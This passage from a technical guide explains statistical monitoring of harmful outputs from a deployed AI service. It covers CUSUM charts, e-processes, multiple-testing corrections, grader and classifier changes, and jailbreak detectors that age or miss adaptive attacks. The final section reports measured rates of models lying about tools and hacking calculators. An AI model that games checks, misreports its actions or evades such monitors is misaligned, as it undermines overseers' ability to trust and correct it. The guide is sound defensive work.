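The limits above belong to a three-sigma control chart, which raises an alarm when a single count is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. If harmful outputs occur independently, their daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For a mean of 20, the upper limit is 20 + 3√20 = 33.4, and a count of 34 or more occurs by chance about once in 370 days.

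This chart is good at catching a sudden large jump but less good at catching a moderate rise that persists, because it doesn't take earlier days' counts into account. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from successive days. SAS's software manual *XCHART Statement* explains that each point on a CUSUM chart uses every sample so far, rather than just one as on the first kind of chart.

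To build a CUSUM, the team first decides what size of rise matters. Suppose it wants to know quickly if the mean goes from 20 to 30. For a count of x, the logarithm of how much more likely that count is with a mean of 30 than with a mean of 20 is

x ln(30/20) − (30 − 20)

This is zero when x equals (30 − 20)/ln(30/20) = 24.66, which is the reference value. A higher count is evidence for the rise and a lower one is evidence against it. Each day the team adds the count to the running total, subtracts 24.66, and resets the total to zero if it has gone negative:

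Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 24.66)

Without the reset, months of low counts would push the running total far below zero and delay the alarm when a new problem began. The table shows five days of counts, with an alarm level of 15.

| Day | Harmful outputs | Above the three-sigma limit of 33.4? | Count minus 24.66 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | No | −2.66 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | No | 2.34 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 31 | No | 6.34 | 8.7 |
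| 4 | 29 | No | 4.34 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 33 | No | 8.34 | 21.4 |

No single count crosses the three-sigma limit, but four days in a row well above 20 are very unusual, and the CUSUM passes 15 on day five.

The CUSUM also gives a rough date for the start of the problem. It was last at zero on day 1, so the team can look for a release, a forum post or a new cluster around day 2.

Weekly cycles and smaller samples need only a small change, which is to scale the reference value with the expected count. For a 50% rise, the reference value is always 1.233 times the expected count, so it would be 27.1 on a weekday with a mean of 22 and 18.5 on a weekend day with a mean of 15.

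A CUSUM tuned to a 50% rise is slow to detect a much smaller one. If the mean rose only 10%, to 22, most days would still subtract from the total, and the alarm might take months. A team that cares about a rise that small can run a second CUSUM with a lower reference value, though this will cause more false alarms.

### Setting the alarm level by simulation

The alarm level of 15 comes from asking how often the CUSUM would cross it by chance. A simulation answers this in four steps.

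1. The computer draws daily counts at random from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20.
2. It runs the CUSUM on them until the total reaches the alarm level, and records the number of days.
3. It repeats this 10,000 times. The average is the average run length.
4. It raises or lowers the alarm level until the average run length is acceptable, then repeats the exercise with a mean of 30 to find the detection delay.

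The team can also calculate the average run length without simulation. Knoth's *pois.cusum.arl* function does this with a Markov chain, which uses a table of the chances of moving from each CUSUM value to every other. Its companion, *pois.cusum.crit*, finds the smallest alarm level that keeps the average run length at or above a target. The figures below are approximate, and each delay assumes the CUSUM starts at zero.

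| Rule | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a rise to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma chart | 370 | 3.9 |
| CUSUM, alarm level 10 | 290 | 2.7 |
| CUSUM, alarm level 15 | 2,200 | 3.6 |
| CUSUM, alarm level 20 | 17,000 | 4.5 |

At level 15, the CUSUM detects the rise slightly sooner than the three-sigma chart and has about a sixth as many false alarms. At level 10, it has slightly more false alarms than the chart but detects the rise more than a day sooner. The CUSUM is therefore clearly better for this rise, though by less than the five-day example might suggest. The two would do equally well against a jump to 60, which both would almost certainly detect on the first day.

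The choice between 10 and 15 depends on how serious the harm is. Moving from 15 to 10 catches each real rise about a day sooner, which prevents some 600 harmful outputs across the service, but adds roughly one false alarm a year. If an investigation takes two analysts a day, the extra false alarm seems worth it for dangerous medical advice but not for mild insults.

Run lengths vary widely around their average. In an example from SigmaXL, a statistics software vendor that also uses 10,000 simulated runs, false alarms are 2,200 days apart on average, but there is still about a 15% chance of one in the first year. A false alarm in a team's second month therefore doesn't by itself show that the level was wrong.

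Harmful outputs often come in bursts, for example when one user with a working jailbreak makes twenty requests in an evening. Daily counts then vary more than a Poisson simulation assumes. If the variance is twice the mean, as it easily could be, a count of 34 or more turns up about every five weeks instead of once a year. The team can check by dividing the variance of its baseline counts by their mean. If the result is well above 1, the Poisson limits are too tight. The team can then simulate by resampling real days from the baseline period, or count affected accounts instead of outputs, which removes much of the burstiness.

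Very large counts cause the opposite problem. The service blocks about 19,000 conversations a week, and three standard deviations of a Poisson count that size are only about 2% of it. An alarm set at a 2% rise would go off constantly because of unimportant changes. Chance has little effect on block counts, so the alarm limit should be the smallest rise that matters.

### Why a daily significance test fails

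Many teams would instead run an ordinary significance test each day and raise an alarm if the p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the chance of a count at least this high if nothing has changed. With a mean of 20, a count of 31 has a p-value of 1.3%, so it would raise an alarm.

The 5% error rate applies to a single test planned in advance. Testing each day's new data at this level for 30 days gives a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, because 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79. Testing the accumulated total each day raises this chance more slowly, since successive totals share most of their data. It still reaches about 25% after 20 tests, and a false alarm is certain if testing continues indefinitely.

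*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the effect of repeated testing on streams of scores from a language model acting as grader. A rolling test, repeated at the 5% level with every new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams without a change in one dataset and 67% in another. In the first dataset, the test also fired before the change happened in 16 of 60 runs that did contain one. On a dashboard showing only that the test had fired, those 16 false alarms would have looked like detections.

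Some methods, such as confidence sequences, stay valid however often the team checks the data. A confidence sequence is a range that the analyst updates after every observation. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value on all days at once, while an ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing it on one planned occasion. The team can therefore raise an alarm on the first day that the whole range lies above an acceptable rate. The ranges are wider than ordinary intervals, so the alarm comes later than a single well-timed test would have allowed.

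Another method, the e-process, works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The analyst starts with an imaginary fund of 1 and bets it each day at odds that are fair if the claim is true, in which case the fund would not grow on average. In the running example, a bet on a mean of 30 multiplies the fund by 1.5ˣ × e⁻¹⁰ after a count of x, and this multiplier averages 1 if the mean is still 20. The five counts in the table would take the fund to 0.34, 0.88, 11.4, 66 and about 1,950.

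If nothing has changed, such a fund has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 (Ville's inequality). An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely, even if the analyst checks every hour for years. Here it would sound on day four. In Li's experiments, an e-process raised a false alarm on 3% of the unchanged streams.

A single fund works poorly for a service that runs for years, because it shrinks while nothing is wrong. On a typical day with a mean of 20, this one loses about 85% of its value. After ten quiet days, a real rise would take about nine days just to bring it back to 1. E-detectors avoid this by starting a new fund every day and tracking either the largest fund or the total of all of them. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an alarm raised when an e-detector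 reaches 1/α has an average run length, or expected time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, of at least 1/α days.

The largest of these funds is the CUSUM in another form. An alarm level of 15 corresponds to a fund of about 438, so the theory guarantees an average run length of at least 438 days. This guarantee can be cautious, as the actual average is about 2,200 days. A team that knows its counts are roughly Poisson is better off simulating the run length. An e-process is more useful when the team can't describe the ordinary variation well enough to simulate it, since many e-processes require only that the scores stay between fixed limits.

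Li compared an e-process with a calibrated Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of the CUSUM. Both kept false alarms low, but they differed widely in how often they detected a subtle change caused by a real switch to another grading model. The e-process detected it in 97% of cases in the first dataset and 83% in the second, compared with 8% and 40% for the Page–Hinkley detector. A low false alarm rate therefore doesn't ensure that a detector will catch real changes. These results come from one preprint testing its own method, with 60 runs per condition, so they don't show that e-processes are generally more sensitive.

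### Tests on language models in 2026

Human labels are scarce, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supplements them with labels from a model. A grader model labels a large batch of items, which gives a first estimate of the error rate. People label a small batch that the model has also labelled, and the average difference between the two sets of labels corrects the first estimate. If the model's labels are good, the result is less noisy than an estimate from human labels alone. If they are bad, the correction still removes the bias, and the method relies on them less.

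The method then calculates a confidence sequence for the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when the sequence's lower bound exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance.

In the language model test, a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from public benchmarks. Each time step supplied one item with a true label and 15 without. From step 200, the researchers added harder questions, chosen because a larger model had got them wrong. The true average error rate passed the allowed limit at step 280. The method raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the version that used only true labels. The added predictions cut the delay from about 250 steps to 220, or 12%. A better grader helped more. The average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five grader models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

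The gain is modest, and the test was easier than monitoring production traffic. Wrong answers to benchmark questions are common, but harmful outputs may occur only once in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, a random sample of 500 human-labeled conversations would contain 0.5 harmful outputs on average, or 0.75 after a 50% rise, and no statistical method could reliably detect that difference. The default settings also allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would delay the alarm further.

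Averaging from the start of monitoring also makes a later rise slow to show. If harmful outputs run at a steady rate for 1,000 days and then double, the average takes another 111 days to rise by 10%. A company using this method should restart the average regularly, though each restart uses up some of the allowance for false alarms.

Zhou and colleagues built a monitor for changes that nobody specified in advance. It uses the text so far to generate guesses about what may have changed, then bets that the next item will show the change. In one version, a language model proposes the guesses as yes-or-no questions. A set of 30 items from before the change serves as the baseline. In a test on restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share that mentioned ambience from 52% to 88%. The language-model version identified the right question and detected the change almost as fast as a monitor built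 with knowledge of what had changed.

The researchers also tested the monitors on real clinical notes that an AI scribe had drafted at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after an update. All the adaptive monitors beat the fixed ones. This test is the closest to real monitoring, but the researchers built the streams from notes on either side of the update, so the change was sharp and its date was known. The shifts also affected a large part of the text. Such a monitor would have almost no evidence of a new harm that appears in one reply in 25,000.

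Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a different kind of alarm, used to monitor a single answer or conversation as it unfolds. A second model scores the text's safety at every step, and the alarm goes off the first time the score falls below a threshold. They use labelled examples to set the threshold so that the share of safe conversations triggering the alarm stays below a chosen level. They compare this simple rule with two monitors based on e-processes.

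On mathematics problems, the e-process monitors caught more wrong answers than the simple rule, but later. The simple rule caught wrong answers about halfway through. On harmful content, the quality of the scores mattered most. With a scorer trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all the harmful answers in one dataset. With Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, they caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in a collection of deliberate attacks.

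These alarms can't show by themselves whether harm is rising across a service, although a team could count them each day and track the counts with a CUSUM. The tests used false alarm levels of 5% and above. At 5%, the hypothetical service would interrupt about 500,000 harmless conversations a week. The guarantee also assumes that new conversations resemble the labelled examples, and conversations that use a new jailbreak don't.

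*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), a short discussion article without experiments, explains why this problem is general. Many statistical guarantees assume that observations are independent, or at least that their order doesn't matter. These assumptions can fail for deployed language models because users adapt to earlier answers, tools feed results back into the conversation, and companies update their models. Xie argues that monitoring should treat whole interactions as the unit and test whether behaviour has changed given what came before. When an alarm shows a change, the old calibration may no longer hold and the team may have to rebuild it.

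None of the four experimental papers tests the conditions a safety team should worry about most: violations rarer than one in 1,000, weekly cycles, and attackers who change their methods when the company responds. In the meantime, a team can test its own alarm by adding invented harmful outputs to a few months of stored counts, starting on a chosen day, and measuring how long the alarm takes to go off.

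### Watching 200 clusters at once

A company usually monitors more than one series. Suppose it tests 200 clusters of conversations for growth every week, each at the 5% level. Even if none is growing, about ten will trigger an alarm each week, and the chance of a week with no alarms is less than 1 in 25,000. Analysts who investigate ten false alarms a week will soon stop investigating alarms.

Pooling the clusters into one series would remove most of the false alarms, but it would hide local problems. Li simulated a fall in answer quality on only one topic. A monitor that pooled the topics did not detect the milder version of this fall at any of three sampling rates, while separate monitors for each topic did. The company therefore needs to test many series and correct for the number of tests.

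The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 200 clusters to at most 10%, a cluster counts as rising only if its p-value is below 0.10/200 = 0.0005. This suits alarms that trigger drastic action. For a list of clusters that analysts will read anyway, it is stricter than necessary and misses many real rises.

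The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, which is more useful for such a list. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with i × q/m, where q is the acceptable false discovery rate and m is the number of tests. The analyst then finds the last position where the p-value is below its limit, and raises an alarm for that cluster and every cluster earlier in the list. Here are the six smallest of 200 p-values, with q at 10%.

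| Position | p-value | Limit | Below its limit? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0017 | 0.0015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0031 | 0.0025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.0060 | 0.0030 | No | No |

All the later p-values in this example are also above their limits, so the procedure raises four alarms. These include the one in position 3, which is above its own limit but counts because it ranks ahead of position 4, which is within its limit. Bonferroni would have raised two alarms. An uncorrected test at 5% would have raised all six, along with perhaps ten others.

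The 10% is an average over many weeks, so in some weeks every alarm will be false. Even if no cluster ever grew, the procedure would raise at least one alarm in up to 10% of weeks, or about five weeks a year. The standard guarantee requires tests that are independent or tend to move together mildly. If a grader changes, all the clusters that share it can jump in the same week, so fifty simultaneous alarms probably have one cause.

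If the team found a cluster because it was growing, it should test the growth on the following week's data.

CUSUM alarm levels also need to be corrected for the number of series monitored. A level that gives one false alarm every 2,200 days for one series gives one every 11 days for 200 similar series. Raising the level from 15 to 20 would lengthen the interval between false alarms across the 200 series to about 12 weeks and delay each detection by about a day. Clusters with different average counts need their own reference values and alarm levels. The function described in R Documentation's *pois.cusum.crit.L0L1* calculates both from the average count and the run lengths the team wants before and after a change.

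### Harms too rare for a chart

The usual formula for three-sigma limits is not valid when counts are small, because the Poisson distribution is then lopsided, according to SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for c and u Control Charts*. Suppose that once every 100 days, on average, staff confirm a case where the model gave serious help with a biological weapon. The expected daily count is 0.01 and the three-sigma limit is 0.31, so every case would cross the limit.

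Counting over longer periods has limited benefit. The company would expect 3.65 cases a year. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, it could raise an alarm only after eight cases in a year. If the true rate doubled, the count would reach eight in only about 45% of years, so the company would probably miss the doubling even after a full year. By then, several more people would have received dangerous help.

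The gaps between cases can give some early evidence of a rise. ASTM's *A Primer on the Poisson Distribution and Applications in Quality Control* notes that the times between events in a Poisson process follow an exponential distribution. If cases come 100 days apart on average, a gap of three days or less has a probability of about 3%, so two cases in one week would justify checking whether they share an account, a prompt or a recent release.

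For harms like this, one confirmed case is enough to justify an alert, and a company shouldn't wait for evidence of a trend. Finding out how the user got past the safeguards and whether others can do the same matters more than knowing whether the rate has risen. The alert has to come from the classifier that checks every conversation.

There may still be enough unconfirmed flags behind these alerts to plot on a chart. If the classifier produces 40 flags a day, a CUSUM could detect a rise to 60 within two or three days. Staff would then label a sample of the flags to find the cause, as they would for a rise in blocks.

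## Keeping figures comparable when models, classifiers or policies change

Suppose a company's rate of harmful output rises from 40 to 66 per 100,000 conversations between March and June. If the company replaced its grader in April, most of the rise may come from the new grader. An alarm would go off whether or not harmful output had really increased, because it responds to any change in the count. At least six kinds of change can make earlier and later figures incomparable in this way.

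| What changes | How a figure can mislead | How to keep it comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The grader mistakes the new model's refusals for answers | Run both models on the same prompts and check the grader by hand |
| Classifier | Blocks fall because the new classifier makes fewer mistakes | Run both classifiers on the same traffic for a few weeks |
| Threshold | More conversations cross a lower threshold | Recalculate old flags from stored scores |
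| Grader | The new grader marks replies that the old one passed | Have both grade the same sample |
| Policy | Something the company used to allow becomes a violation | Regrade stored conversations under the new policy |
| User mix | A product with a high rate grows faster than the others | Compare rates within each product |

All of these remedies depend on knowing what changed and when. The company should record the model, classifier and policy versions, each change to the system prompt, and the grader's model, instructions and settings for every label it assigns.

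### Two changes on the same day

Companies often release a new model together with an updated classifier, and production traffic then shows only their combined effect. A fixed test set can separate the two, because the company can run the same prompts through all four combinations. Suppose 1,000 violating prompts produce these numbers of harmful outputs:

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
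| Old model | 40 | 25 |
| New model | 90 | 45 |

With the old classifier in place, the new model produces more than twice as many harmful outputs as its predecessor. The new classifier offsets most of this increase, so a team that tested only the complete system before and after the release would see the figure rise from 40 to 45 and conclude that little had changed. However, the model itself is now less resistant to jailbreaks that get past the classifier.

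The set should also include harmless prompts, to show whether a release has raised the false positive rate. When the company adds newly discovered jailbreaks, it should track them as a separate series. If it mixes them into the old set, the success rate will change because the prompts are different.

### Replacing a classifier

A new classifier can first run in a shadow deployment while the old one still decides what to block. During this overlap period, both score the same conversations. Suppose the old classifier at the hypothetical service flags its usual 18,990 conversations in a week and the new one flags 15,400.

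| Which classifier flagged them | Conversations | Share violating in a labelled sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 14,000 | – |
| Old only | 4,990 | 4% |
| New only | 1,400 | 50% |

The team needs to label only conversations on which the classifiers disagree. Labeling a hundred from each group takes under seven hours. The new classifier misses about 200 violating conversations that the old one caught, but catches 700 that the old one missed. Its recall is therefore 95%, compared with 90% for the old one, and it makes about 4,100 fewer mistakes. However, misuse would seem to fall by a fifth on a chart of blocks on the day of the switch.

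The old and new classifiers should overlap for at least a full week, because weekday and weekend traffic differ. The old classifier should also keep running in shadow for a few weeks after the switch. Some users will rephrase blocked prompts and try again, which a shadow run of the new classifier can't show because its blocks aren't enforced.

Some classifiers, such as the linear probe in Anthropic's cascade, take the main model's internal activations as input. When a company replaces the main model, those activations change, so the classifier's scores change even if the company hasn't modified the classifier.

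Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how updates to open models affect the false positive rates of guardrail probes. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with its successor without changing the probe or threshold. In 18 comparisons across 16 updates, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

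AUC, the usual accuracy check, would not have shown any of this. It never changed by more than 0.0058, because it measures only how the scores rank prompts. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same while many more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

The one drop in the false positive rate was more dangerous than the increases because recall fell too. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's false positive rate dropped by about 95%, and its recall fell from 74% to 37%. A team watching complaints would have welcomed the drop in false positives.

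Companies may see such large changes less often than these counts suggest. Eight of the eleven came from a group of nine comparisons that mostly replaced a raw model with its chat-trained version, which few companies would do under a live classifier. In the other group, almost all the comparisons were updates to models that already had such training, and three of nine showed a change that large. The two groups also differed in their data and prompt format, so the type of update may not fully explain the difference.

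The repair takes little work and no new labels. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and moved the threshold until the probe flagged 1% of them. In the first group, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Recall may not return to its old level, so the company should check it separately on known violations.

### Replacing a grader

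The company links two graders by having both grade the same sample. Suppose that in a sample from March, the old grader finds 40 harmful outputs per 100,000 conversations and the new one finds 60. The new grader finds 1.5 times as many, so its later figure of 66 corresponds to about 66 / 1.5 = 44 on the old scale. The rate has risen by 10% since March, not by the 65% you would get from comparing 66 with 40.

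This works only if the ratio holds in each category. Here is a case in which it doesn't, with all figures per 100,000 conversations.

| Category | Old grader, overlap | New grader, overlap | Ratio | New grader, June | June on the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 30 | 30 | 1.0 | 12 | 12 |
| Bad medical advice | 10 | 30 | 3.0 | 54 | 18 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 1.5 | 66 | 30 |

The two graders agree on harassment, but the new one flags three times as much bad medical advice as the old one. Converting each category separately gives a June figure of 30, down 25% since March, whereas using the overall ratio gave 44, up 10%. The table also shows an 80% rise in bad medical advice, which matters more than either total.

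The conversion also adds uncertainty. If the overlap sample contains 100,000 conversations and the new grader marks 60 of them, including all 40 that the old one marked, the old grader finds two-thirds of what the new one finds, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 79%. June's 66 could therefore correspond to between 36 and 52 on the old scale, even before allowing for random variation in the 66 itself, so the company can't tell whether the rate rose. With an overlap sample of a million conversations, the range would shrink to about 41.5 to 46.5.

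A ratio is the right conversion only when the new grader is better or worse at recognising real violations. If it marks 20 more harmless conversations per 100,000 by mistake, the company should subtract 20. For a June figure of 66 the choice hardly matters, since subtraction gives 46 and the ratio gives 44. But if the new grader's figure later fell to 24, subtraction would give 4 and the ratio would give 16. The company can find out which conversion applies by reading the conversations that only the new grader marked. If most are real violations, the old series was too low, and the company may prefer to revise it upwards.

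Errors also build up when a company links one grader to the next over several years. With overlaps of 100,000 conversations like the one above, four replacements would leave a margin of error of about 36% either way. A better method is to keep one random sample and have each new grader mark it from scratch. OpenAI did something similar after its graders changed, recomputing GPT-5's results on its conventional safety tests so that Williams and colleagues could compare them with later models' results.

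### When no conversion works

Some grader changes cannot be corrected for. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of the same language models score up to 348 machine learning research proposals and found three kinds of change.

- **The level moves.** Qwen 3.6 scored proposals about 0.3 standard deviations more generously than Qwen 3.5, and broadly kept their order. A conversion can correct the average.
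- **The order changes.** Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more generous on strong ones. No single conversion can fix this, so the old items need new scores.
- **The scale collapses.** Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each, so a team that read only the explanations would have noticed nothing. The only safe response is not to use it.

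GPT-5.5 was a stricter grader than GPT-5.4, but the newer Qwen was more lenient than the older one, so a company can't know in advance which way a newer grader will differ.

Zhang and Yang propose that, before switching graders, a team run a check of about 200 calls on a small set of selected "anchor" items. The team checks, in order, whether the new grader still separates good items from bad, whether it changes their order by more than the old grader's variation from run to run, and whether the average has moved. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after much of the data had been collected, but the thresholds gave a sensible diagnosis on two further pairs of models.

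Anchors are better at detecting a change than at measuring it. The shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 anchors but 0.73 on a larger pool of proposals. This problem would be worse in safety work, where a random set of 48 conversations would almost certainly contain no violations. A team therefore has to fill its anchor set with known violations and borderline cases. It can use that set to detect a change in the grader, but it has to estimate the conversion ratio from a large random sample, or a stratified one with the correct weights. The study graded research proposals on a scale, and yes-or-no safety labels may behave differently.

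A grader that the company never changes avoids these problems for as long as it lasts. The company has to freeze the grader's instructions too, because they matter as much as the model. Li produced a realistic shift by telling the same model to penalise every error and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. A company cannot freeze a grader that somebody else hosts. During *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, a provider withdrew access to one of the models. An upgrade within one model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. Regrading the same 20 essays on a schedule caught four of the five shifts, a good result for so little work. A company that relies on a hosted grader should run such a check every week and start the overlap with a successor well before the old version disappears.

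### New policies and new users

A policy change alters what counts as a violation. Suppose the hypothetical company forbids scripts for buying up concert tickets, and 2,000 conversations a week ask for one. The prevalence of violating requests immediately rises from 0.10% to 0.12%, although users are asking for the same things. If the company stores labels by category, it can continue the old series by leaving out the new category. To extend the new series backwards, it has to regrade stored conversations under the new rules.

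This requires the original text. As a compromise with privacy, the company could keep a random sample under tight access for a year and delete the rest on schedule. But a sample of 20,000 would contain only about four of the ticket requests, so the company could reliably extend the series backwards only for fairly common violations.

Changes in the user mix are harder to spot because nobody at the company decides on them. Suppose that 8 million of the service's 10 million weekly conversations take place in its app, where 0.05% are violating, and 2 million come through its API, where 0.3% are. The overall rate is 0.1%. If API traffic doubles, the overall rate rises to 0.133%, even though the rate within each product hasn't changed.

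Epidemiologists deal with this by direct standardisation, which applies each group's current rate to a fixed mix of groups. With the original mix, the rate is still 0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 0.3% = 0.1%. The company needs both figures, because the standardised rate shows that neither group of users is behaving worse, but the number of violating conversations has still risen from 10,000 to 16,000 a week.

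### How quickly detectors age

Freezing a classifier makes its measurements more consistent, but attackers keep changing their methods. Piet and colleagues studied how fast a frozen classifier deteriorates using JailbreaksOverTime, a collection of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

Most of the jailbreaks come from a simulation. The researchers collected 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them, and extracted 76 suitable jailbreaks. For each day they drew ten at random. On average, half the draws favoured jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. This produced 3,000 examples. The researchers also collected jailbreaks from sites such as Reddit and Discord, checked them by hand and discarded most of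 them, which left about 900. They added a harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one, and took the harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. If attackers had sent 1,000 jailbreaks every week, its weekly count would have fallen from 998 to 945. This error is small compared with the effect of a new grader, but it makes the trend look better than it is.

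Piet and colleagues then tried self-training, in which they retrained the detector each week on its own labels for the new prompts, as if those labels were all correct. Over the whole period, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and retraining on perfect human labels did no better.

Self-training needs enough human labels at the start. When the detector began with one week of human labels instead of a month, self-training could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, the detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining, compared with 95.5% without retraining. Retraining only on the prompts the detector was least sure about, to save money, also removed the benefit.

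A stronger reason to doubt that the result would hold in production is that jailbreaks may be much rarer there. About one prompt in six in JailbreaksOverTime is a jailbreak, so at a false positive rate of 0.1% nearly all the detector's "jailbreak" labels are correct. At the same rate, the hypothetical service's 10 million weekly conversations would produce about 10,000 false labels. If the traffic contained 1,000 real jailbreaks, about 90% of the detector's training examples of jailbreaks would be harmless. A company would need to have people check the labels or set a much stricter threshold for using them.

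The simulation was also unrealistic because it drew from 76 jailbreaks whose popularity changed gradually, and no attacker tried to evade the detector. When Piet and colleagues tested two automated attacks that were missing from the training data, the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful output. Active Monitoring, which tests what a suspected jailbreak does, caught 51% and 79%. The data are also nearly three years old.

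Frequent retraining makes trends harder to measure, because figures from before and after each update are not comparable. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production classifier that went through six rounds of updates in response to new jailbreaks and new kinds of harm. A company can keep its protection current and its figures comparable by using two classifiers. The latest version does the blocking, while a frozen version scores the same traffic without blocking anything and is used to measure the trend. Every few months, the company runs the latest version over stored traffic to see how much the frozen one has begun to miss.

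### Newer tests of changing traffic

A threshold can also fail because real users' prompts differ from the prompts used to set it. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors so that each would flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four language models it was protecting. Most of the other detectors also exceeded 5%. Larger calibration samples would not have helped, because the curated prompts scored lower than real ones.

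Recalibrating on real prompts brought MTK's false positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also lowered recall, which had depended on the extra flags. On Llama 2, MTK's average recall across twelve jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

Averages also hid large differences between attack families. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of attacks that add a specially constructed string of characters to the request when its false positive rate was 5.4%, and all of them when the rate was 7.6%. Moving the threshold slightly could therefore make a whole family of attacks appear on a company's charts or disappear from them. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting recall for each family at a fixed false positive rate, which would at least reveal the cause of such a change.

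The attackers in the study used published jailbreaks and did not adapt, and the models were older open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Recall in the study is the share of attack prompts recognised, whether or not they would have produced anything harmful. The exact percentages probably won't transfer to a current commercial system, but the advice to calibrate on real traffic should still apply.

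Other researchers have tried to detect when a classifier needs recalibrating. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a monitor detected a change to real jailbreak text in 17 of 20 runs, after 32.6 steps on average. The researchers chose when the change began, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a gradual one. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a detector for a similar purpose, which uses the model's internal representations of attacks to flag when they no longer resemble known sources. It doesn't determine whether an attack succeeded, so a team would still need graders for that.

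### Setting an expected rate before a release

A newly released model has no baseline, because the old model's rates may no longer apply and collecting new ones takes weeks. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, provides expected rates before release. The new model writes the next reply in real conversations that users had with the old model, and graders with fixed instructions measure how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. After the release, the company checks the forecast by running the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

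That check is the most useful part for monitoring, because the company commits to a number and a method before it knows the result. Williams and colleagues tested the approach on four versions of GPT-5. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the real outcomes, but made the forecasts for earlier releases in hindsight.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, compared with seven for OpenAI's conventional test. The sizes it forecast were less accurate. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

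A much simpler method, which assumes that every rate stays the same as with the previous model, did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, so there is no evidence that it was better). The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
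|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Assuming no change works well when little changes, as with harassment, but it would have missed the threefold rise in lying about tools, which the simulation predicted almost exactly. The simulation was closer than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least half. A company mainly needs warning of large changes, so the simulation is more useful than its overall tie with the no-change assumption suggests.

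The 21-fold error on calculator hacking is harder to excuse because even the direction was wrong. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7, but it tripled, so anyone relying on the forecast would have stopped worrying about a growing problem. Most of the simulation's shortfall against the simpler method comes from this category.

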